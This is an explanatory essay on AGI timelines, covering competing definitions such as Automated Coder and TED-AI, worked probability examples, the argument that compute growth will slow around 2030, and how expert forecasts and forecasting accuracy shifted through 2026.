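# Can Evidence from 2029–2030 Settle When Artificial General Intelligence Will Arrive?

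## What is an AGI timeline, and what would count as AGI arriving?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive. Published forecasts run from 2027 to beyond 2100, and some forecasters have changed theirs by years within a few months. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, argues that the years around 2030 will narrow this range, because the computing power and research staff behind recent progress cannot keep growing at current rates for much longer. Either AI becomes able to sustain its own progress by about then, or progress slows. Whether evidence from 2029 and 2030 could settle when AGI will arrive depends partly on how forecasters define AGI, and their definitions often differ.

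### Timelines as probability distributions

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates instead of naming one. The table below gives an invented forecast that begins at the start of 2027. Its second column shows the annual hazard, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. For example, the chance that AGI arrives in 2029 is 15.3%, which is that year's hazard (20%) multiplied by the chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028 (76.5%).

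| Year | Annual hazard | Chance AGI arrives that year | Chance it has arrived by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2028 | 15% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| 2029 | 20% | 15.3% | 38.8% |
| 2030 | 20% | 12.2% | 51.0% |
| 2031 | 10% | 4.9% | 55.9% |
| 2032 | 5% | 2.2% | 58.1% |
| Later years | 5% each | falling slowly | 75% around the end of 2042, 90% in 2060 |

The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, here the end of 2030. The 10% mark lies three years before the median and the 90% mark thirty years after it, so the spread is wide and lopsided. Real forecasts often have this shape. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, co-author Eli Lifland put the 10th percentile at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085, but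 has since moved these dates much earlier. A 2026 listing on the forecasting platform Metaculus showed a median of November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

Two forecasters can share a median date for AGI and still update very differently if it hasn't arrived by then. The forecaster in the table and a second forecaster, who puts the hazard at 16% every year, both start with a median at the end of 2030. If 2030 ends without AGI, and neither learns anything else or changes their yearly hazards, the first forecaster's median moves to 2043, while the second's moves only to the end of 2034. 80,000 Hours expects a pattern like the one in the table, with the hazard dropping substantially if AI able to contribute to AI research has not appeared by 2028–2032.

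### Competing definitions

80,000 Hours defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Almost all" and "most" are imprecise, and small changes in wording can greatly change people's answers about when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median answer was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully take over every occupation. Machines that could do the first could presumably do the second, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by what respondents believed about technology.

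The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. One is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More precisely, the company could remove every human coder, give the AI 5% of its computing power, and still move as fast as it would have with human coders and no AI. This is a higher bar than AI writing most of the code, because human engineers may still decide what to build and catch mistakes when AI does most of the writing.

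A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also needs research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They now expect it in 2027. No company is likely to run that experiment, or the coding equivalent, so outsiders will have to judge from indirect evidence whether a company has passed either point.

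Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's working test is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. This test looks looser than the definition, because a system could replace nearly every accountant and still be worse than the best one.

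Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost, including any new jobs created later. This definition covers physical work, which the remote-work test leaves out. Because cost counts, a system that does a clerk's job for ten times a clerk's wage would not qualify. Including new jobs matters because people who lose work to machines tend to find other work, which AI would also have to be able to take over.

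A hypothetical AI system at a leading lab in 2029 writes and maintains all the lab's code, using 4% of the lab's computers. It chooses experiments about as well as the lab's average researcher. With some preparation it can take over 80% of American remote jobs, but it does badly on projects that run for years and on decisions that nobody can judge for months. It cannot operate a robot. It earns its owner $150 billion a year in profit.

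This system is an Automated Coder but not a Superhuman AI Researcher, because its research taste is only average. It can do 80% of remote jobs, which is too few to count as TED-AI. It falls far short of Newman's test, since nurses, builders and cooks would all still be at work. Whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter depends on how one counts "most economically valuable work", and people could reasonably disagree about that. So a forecaster who had predicted "AGI by 2029" and a skeptic could both claim to have been right, even if they agreed about what the system can do.

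The word "timelines" also covers other end points. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, lists several that are consequences rather than capabilities, including the first impact in the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could come long after a capability milestone or quite soon after it.

### How developers build current models

Most timeline arguments extrapolate from one family of systems, large language models, and from four ways of improving them that 80,000 Hours describes.

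In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed a neural network text with a piece missing. The network consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. It guesses the missing piece, and the training program compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that would have improved the guess. Trillions of repetitions produce a base model with broad knowledge. More computing power allows more parameters and more text, and prediction error falls in a regular way as computing power rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in computing power has brought roughly the same gain.

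Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks comes next. Developers give the model a problem with an answer they can verify, such as a math puzzle, and let it write out a chain of reasoning. If the answer is right, they adjust the parameters to make that kind of reasoning more likely. Before 2023 this hardly worked, because the chains broke down before they reached any right answers to reward. In late 2024 OpenAI's model o1, trained this way, scored 70% on a set of science questions called GPQA Diamond, about level with people who hold PhDs in the relevant fields. A year earlier, GPT-4 had done little better than guessing on the same questions. Correct solutions can then serve as training material for the next model. Reinforcement learning now takes up most of the computing power that developers spend on training. The method is limited because much of what people do at work has no answer that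 anyone can check quickly.

When someone uses a trained model, the developer can let it produce more reasoning before it answers, which raises accuracy but uses more computing power per question. The group 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute and o1 for about an hour. The AI systems that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, produced more than 100 billion tokens (word fragments) in the process. A person producing 300 tokens a minute without sleeping would need over 600 years to match that. Developers can also train a new model to give the slow model's answers immediately, then let the new model think for longer too.

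An agent is a model that can act because developers have surrounded it with software that gives it a memory and tools such as a web browser. It plans how to reach a goal, takes a step, reads the result, revises the plan and continues until it finishes or gives up. Reliability matters a great deal because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. A modest gain in per-step reliability can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one in a single generation, which is one reason observers who judge by usefulness keep getting surprised.

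Forecasters often combine much of this into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and 80,000 Hours puts its historical growth at more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Effective compute has therefore grown about 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. By this measure, the chips that trained GPT-4 in three months could have trained a model with the abilities of GPT-2, its predecessor from 2019, some 300,000 times over. At twelvefold a year, a gain of that size takes about five years. But effective compute measures what goes into a model, so a twelvefold increase does not make the model twelve times as capable, and nobody knows how much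 effective compute AGI would take.

### Who could declare that AGI has arrived

Nobody has general authority to do so. Forecasting platforms come closest, because they have to close their questions somehow. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies the rules of the Metaculus question with the November 2030 median. A single unified system must:

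- pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert-minded judges try to unmask it,
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions,
- score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a large set of exam questions,
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The question can be resolved by a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote among the question's author and two AI experts the author picks. The imagined 2029 system would fail the model car test. A system that passed all four tests might still be unable to hold down an office job for a month, since none of the tests resembles office work.

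Other markets depend on what a company announces. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, lists a market called *When will any company achieve AGI?* Its rules require a company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" does not count. Traders put the chance of such an announcement before 2031 at 73%. The Information suggested that such bets may hold clues to when AGI will arrive, but traders are betting at least as much on how marketing and legal advice will affect what companies announce.

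OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how ambiguous company statements about AGI can be. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Days earlier, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". The company's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. ARC Prize, whose test Astra nearly solved in one setup, said the result did not prove AGI because the test's game worlds are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

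For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made money depend on whether AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI existed, which made the loose definition in OpenAI's Charter a problem. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors, a test that the imagined system would pass within a year. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue depended on the panel's decision.

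That arrangement appears to have ended. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive and OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor a panel, and Willison concludes that the clause is gone. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI did not address those rights in April, but even if that provision survives, it expires at the end of 2030, so it seems unwise to count on the panel for a ruling.

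### Arrival, distance and method

Data from 2029 and 2030 could bear on three questions that people often confuse. One is whether AGI has arrived. Answering it mostly requires picking a definition and testing a system against it, which is tedious but feasible, and the answer can be a plain yes or no.

If AGI has not arrived, it is harder to establish how near it is. A forecaster needs a measure that rises steadily and some idea of what value would correspond to AGI. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and then has to guess what length would correspond to an Automated Coder. Better data can make the trend more certain without revealing what that length is.

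The question of method is whether the present approach can reach AGI. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and agents may be enough with more computing power, or they may lack something, such as the ability to keep learning from experience after training. If these methods produce AGI by 2030, all three questions will be answered. If AGI has not arrived by then, only the question of arrival will be answered, because the methods might need three more years of chips or might never produce AGI.

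## Why might the years around 2030 tell us more than other years?

A forecaster who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, learns little from a few more years without it. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, thinks this chance is unusually high now because the inputs to AI progress are growing unusually fast, and that it will fall when their growth slows. If he is right, a forecaster can learn more from the years around 2030 than from the same number of years in, say, the 2040s.

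### From inputs to hazard

Todd's two inputs are compute and research labor. He estimates that the compute available for training and running AI triples each year. *AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly lower growth rate for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With three times the compute, developers can run more copies of a model, train a larger successor and test more ideas for better algorithms, so the gains compound. The research workforce has grown quickly too. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years.

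Neither compute nor the research workforce can grow this fast for long. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced chip production, so further growth will increasingly depend on new factories. The number of people able to do the research is also limited. Todd expects growth in compute to slow after 2028, perhaps to 50% a year, and growth in the workforce to slow in the early 2030s.

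Todd argues that progress would slow as well, because each discovery makes the next one harder. A steady rate of progress therefore takes an exponentially growing research effort, and keeping the existing chips and researchers is not enough to sustain it. Scarce compute also slows work on algorithms, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments. He estimates that with slower growth in compute, two years of progress would take three to five years. If growth in the workforce also slowed dramatically, it could take five to seven.

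AI could prevent this slowdown by generating enough revenue to pay for its next round of training, or by doing enough of the research to make up for the shortage of people. Todd describes a race between these possibilities and the limits on growth. He calls the years around 2028–2032 the "moment of truth" because, if neither has happened by then, he expects AGI to become less likely to arrive in any given year.

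A slowdown could also reinforce itself. If AI remains a tool for well-defined tasks, companies will eventually have automated most of those tasks, and revenue will stop growing. Free models will catch up with paid ones and reduce profits, which will make the next increase in compute harder to fund. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a more gradual slowdown. Larger projects take longer to get from planning to a finished product, and investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars will probably build in stages, checking the returns from each before starting the next.

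### "This decade or bust"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He had once doubted short timelines because it seemed unreasonable to treat the present decade as special. He changed his mind after deciding that people should start from their uncertainty about how much effective compute AGI needs, and derive their uncertainty about the year from that. He estimated that effective compute would grow by about ten orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, at its best.

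Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs between zero and twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that a forecaster considers every point in that range equally likely. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, developers cover slightly more than one order of magnitude annually, so about 9% of the probability falls in each year. If progress then slows to a third of that pace, only 3% falls in each year, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about how hard AGI is.

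Aschenbrenner attributed the current pace of AI progress largely to gains that can happen only once. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending a meaningful share of national income, but after that their budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers can switch from general-purpose processors to specialized AI chips, and from very precise arithmetic to less precise arithmetic, but they will run out of such switches. He was least sure about algorithms, where he expected progress to slow once most of the available talent was already working on AI. He concluded that people could reasonably disagree about the median date for AGI, but that the single most likely year should fall around the late 2020s.

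Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, reached a similar conclusion in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, although he was much less impressed by the models of the time. His main complaint was that they did not learn on the job as a person does. He gave even odds that AI would do this by 2032. He still described AGI timelines as "this decade or bust", but immediately softened this to say that the probability per year would be lower after 2030.

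Patel's forecast is fragile because his 2032 date falls after the slowdown he predicts. If learning on the job turns out to be slightly harder for AI than he thinks, the delay could be much longer than a year or two, and he accepted that the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s. In a reply to his essay, an *AI 2027* co-author broadly agreed with his reasoning but gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028. The co-author expected AI to speed up research once it could code better than people, so ideas that seem likely to come in 2032 would arrive years earlier.

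The agreement between Todd, Aschenbrenner and Patel is weaker support than it looks. All three start from the same rapid growth in compute and treat it as a main cause of progress, so if that is a mistake, they are all wrong.

### How much a slowdown could delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turned this reasoning into a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time human experts need to do the task. The evaluation group METR measures time horizon mainly on software tasks.

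In the model, time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Because β is positive, each percentage improvement in algorithms is harder to get than the last. If E stopped growing, A would keep rising, but its percentage growth would dwindle. Todd's argument depends on this step. In the long run, the growth rate of A is proportional to that of E. Since compute and time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

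To check the theory, the researchers looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. Those trained with more compute had longer time horizons, roughly as the theory predicts, although the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers did not consider this evidence decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The projected date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, moved from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. The 80% milestone is delayed more because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

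These dates are already outdated, because the researchers assumed that time horizons double every seven months and 80,000 Hours now puts the doubling time at four months. On that trend, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about 2028, before most of the slowdown. The pattern of delays probably matters more than the dates. A slowdown would barely delay milestones that AI was about to reach, but could delay more distant ones by many years.

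The main version of the model leaves out research labor altogether, so it rules out by assumption the possibility that AI researchers keep progress going. An appendix adds labor back:

growth in time horizon = s × [c + r × ((1 − a) × c + a × w)]

Here c and w are the logarithmic growth rates of compute and research labor, a is labor's share in producing better algorithms, r measures how strongly research effort improves those algorithms, and s converts effective compute into time horizon.

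Nobody knows these constants well, but suppose a is one half and r is 1, and that compute has been tripling every year while research labor doubles every two years. If growth in compute then falls to 50% a year and labor stops growing, progress slows to a third of its earlier pace. Advances that took two years would take six, in line with Todd's estimate. To restore the earlier pace without faster growth in compute, research labor would have to grow about elevenfold every year.

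Hiring more people could never do that. AI researchers might, but they run on the same scarce chips, so most of the increase would have to come from each one becoming more capable or able to run on less compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the objection that compute shortages would stop AI from accelerating its own progress, and finds it unconvincing. 80,000 Hours (2025), in a newsletter on reasons to expect a longer path to AGI, gave the objection more weight and noted that automated research could run into limits too. Knowing the constants in the formula would largely settle this disagreement.

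### Todd's three scenarios

Todd divides the future into three scenarios, with rough weights that assume no major deliberate pause in AI development.

- **Fast (40%).** AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, perhaps as early as 2027. Revenue and capability trends continue, and AI speeds up AI research at least a little.
- **Medium (30%).** Transformative AI has not arrived by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but developers are already close. AI that can automate coding arrives in the early 2030s, and transformative AI before 2036. After automated coding, progress may accelerate within about a year or continue more gradually.
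- **Long and others (30%).** AI becomes very good at well-defined tasks but cannot do the long, vague ones that would transform research or the economy. If the economy can't supply enough compute to get past this, the world looks fairly normal for decades, though with a lot of automation.

Todd warns that these weights can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, and he doesn't tie them to a single milestone. But in an interview with Qureshi, he described a range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, so the example below treats the scenarios as forecasts of AGI.

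### What a 2030 without AGI would change

Suppose 2030 ends without AGI. By Bayes' rule, each scenario's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability of this outcome under that scenario, then divided by the sum of these products so that the new weights add up to 100%. Todd gives no such probabilities, so those in the table are illustrative.

| | Fast | Medium | Long and others |
|---|---|---|---|
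| Weight in late 2026 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Weight multiplied by chance | 4% | 27% | 30% |
| **New weight (divided by the total, 61%)** | **7%** | **44%** | **49%** |

If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the fast scenario is nearly ruled out. The medium and long scenarios, which started out equally likely, remain almost equally likely because neither involves anything decisive happening by then. We would therefore learn very little from the absence of AGI alone about whether it was five years away or thirty.

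Telling the scenarios apart requires an observation with a high likelihood ratio, meaning one that is much more probable under one scenario than under another. Suppose researchers agree in advance on a test of whether AI can run long, loosely defined projects, and AI has an 80% chance of passing it by the end of 2030 under the fast and medium scenarios but only a 20% chance under the long one. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of four between the medium and long scenarios.

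| After no AGI by the end of 2030 | Fast | Medium | Long and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the test | 10% | 70% | 19% |
| AI fails the test | 3% | 18% | 79% |

The test raises the probability of the medium scenario to 70% or lowers it to 18%, depending on the result. So most of what a forecaster could learn in 2029 and 2030 about the distance to AGI would have to come from indicators like this one, and a likelihood ratio of four is quite hard for a single indicator to reach.

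The conclusion about the medium and long scenarios does not depend much on Todd's starting weights. If the fast scenario starts at 65% and the other two share the rest equally, the weights after 2030 become 16% for fast, 40% for medium and 44% for long. The drop in the fast scenario's weight is less certain because it depends on how AGI is defined. Todd counts as fast a forecast in which AI automates coding between 2027 and 2030 and beats human experts at almost everything one to three years later. On that schedule, the fast scenario could easily be underway at the end of 2030 without AGI by a strict definition. If the chance of no AGI by then under the fast scenario is 40% instead of 10%, the scenario keeps a weight of 22% under Todd's starting weights.

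### Where the argument is open to doubt

Even if growth slowed to 50% a year, compute would increase almost 58-fold over ten years. At today's rate of tripling each year, that takes a little under four years. The 2030s might therefore bring about as much growth in compute as the period from 2026 to 2030. Todd expects progress to slow gradually, and his medium scenario depends on progress continuing. "Bust" is too strong a word, and a forecaster who cut the hazard to almost nothing in 2031 would be overreacting.

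The argument also assumes that growing inputs lead to important ideas. Todd notes that new ways of improving models have appeared every year or two, and more fundamental advances, such as deep learning, about once a decade. He credits this to researchers who look for a new method when an old one starts to yield less, and expects it to continue as long as compute and talent keep growing. The 80,000 Hours newsletter cites François Chollet, an AI researcher who thinks the current approach is fatally flawed and needs new ideas, which might take time to find.

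If AGI depends on one missing fundamental idea, and such ideas arrive about once a decade regardless of spending, the hazard would be around 10% a year both before and after 2030. The years around 2030 would then tell us no more than other years. The history of reasoning models counts somewhat against this view, since training models on chains of reasoning hardly worked until the underlying models were reliable enough. This suggests that ideas and compute depend on each other, but one example can't show that the next idea will also depend on compute. The assumption that it will seems to be the weakest part of the case for a falling hazard.

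The date of the slowdown is also less certain than "2030" suggests. Todd's window runs for five years, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue could postpone the slowdown by paying for more factories and power plants. A war over Taiwan or a deep recession could bring it forward, but interrupting the trend that way would reveal little about whether it had been leading to AGI. For simplicity, Whitfill and colleagues also leave out the lag between obtaining chips and releasing the models they train. If growth in compute slows in 2029 and the effect on models takes a year to appear, observers at the end of 2030 will have about one year of evidence, which is probably too little to tell a lasting slowdown from a disappointing year.

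If the forecasters who expect AGI-like milestones in 2027 or 2028 are right, the question will be settled before 2029. If they are wrong, much of the evidence will still come in before the end of 2030. Suppose, in the worked example, that AGI has an equal chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030 under the fast scenario. If AGI does not arrive, that scenario's weight falls from 40% today to 34% at the end of 2027, 27% at the end of 2028, 18% at the end of 2029 and 7% at the end of 2030. More than half of the fall comes in 2029 and 2030, but the evidence builds up gradually over all four years.

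Todd also writes that "the evidence will never be decisive one way or another" and that reasonable people will keep making different judgment calls. He is mainly discussing whether to believe, before 2030, that AGI will arrive by then, and its arrival would end that dispute. His caution seems right for the question of how far away AGI is. In the worked example, even a favorable result on a strong test leaves the long scenario with a 19% chance. A second, independent test of the same strength would cut that to 6%, but independent tests will be hard to find because most tests measure the same few companies' models.

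## Why have expert forecasts moved so much?

Real forecasts of AGI have swung back and forth, unlike the forecast in the worked example, which follows the evidence as it accumulates over four years. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to the end of 2030. By November 2026, he and his co-authors thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If forecasts move this much for reasons unrelated to how near AGI is, a change in expert opinion in 2029 or 2030 would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

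### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was already 2028 because his forecast included a long tail of later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), by another member of the team, suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

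The table shows how the two main forecasters' medians have moved since then. AGI here means TED-AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
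| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained many of the earlier changes. Kokotajlo added a year to his forecast in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland added two years to his in July 2025, after the group corrected its model and evidence emerged that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In December the group released a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

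Some newspapers made this change look bigger than it was by comparing the year Kokotajlo had previously considered most likely with the new median. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the longer forecasts as vindication, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* in November 2025 that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He may still be right, but the forecasts he cited had started to shorten again within five months.

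AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened both men's medians by well over a year because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a further change as slight. METR then reported that AI was substantially accelerating research at Anthropic. In response, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Lifland had put the easier milestone, an Automated Coder, at January 2030, so his forecast moved by more than two years in under three months.

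Other people who publish dated forecasts moved in the same directions. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT. During 2025, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, while Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The comparison is informal and rough, since the forecasters used different definitions and some gave no clear range. But the reversal is clear, and it extended beyond people who give dates. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and described them as a powerful alien tool two months later.

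### Panels that moved less

Larger surveys have been much steadier. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks for forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

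Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives in 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance that it arrives in 2065 or earlier. Without the assumption, the chance that AGI has arrived would reach 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

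The panel also forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an Anthropic model on May 8, three days before the survey closed. If the task length keeps doubling every four months, it will pass eight hours within half a year of that result.

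The institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025, which asked participants to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. So most of the panel changed their answers little while the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. However, the panel answered before the METR report on Anthropic was published, and its answers could be different now.

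### How well earlier forecasts did

A forecaster whose estimates change a lot might still be more accurate than one whose estimates stay the same. There are no accuracy results yet for forecasts of AGI, but there are some for shorter-range questions about AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about existential risks and related technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades the first 38 questions with known answers. Participants badly underestimated progress on three language-model benchmarks and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across all four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average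 chance of 9.7% and AI experts 24.6%.

The same people expected far more progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture than has happened, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and even the group median showed no advantage over it.

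People who followed AI closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI checked predictions about 2025 from 421 people, mostly early-career and worried about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated results on one coding test (88% against an actual 81%) and underestimated them on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Their largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

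Half of this group expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those respondents predicted 2025 about as well as those who gave later dates, possibly because some people with long timelines also expect fast progress on benchmarks but don't think benchmarks reveal much about how far away AGI is. Accuracy over one year therefore gives little guidance about whose AGI date to trust.

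*AI 2027* can also be tested, because it contained many specific numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August to 70–90%. Progress varied widely between measures. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that by the group's own scoring the speedup of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centers. Revenue, however, has exceeded the scenario's prediction. The leading company in *AI 2027* earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

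That last comparison comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open math problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, though events they predicted for six months ahead usually happened within 18 months.

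Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasts generally underestimated AI's abilities and revenue, but most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

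### Different milestones under one name

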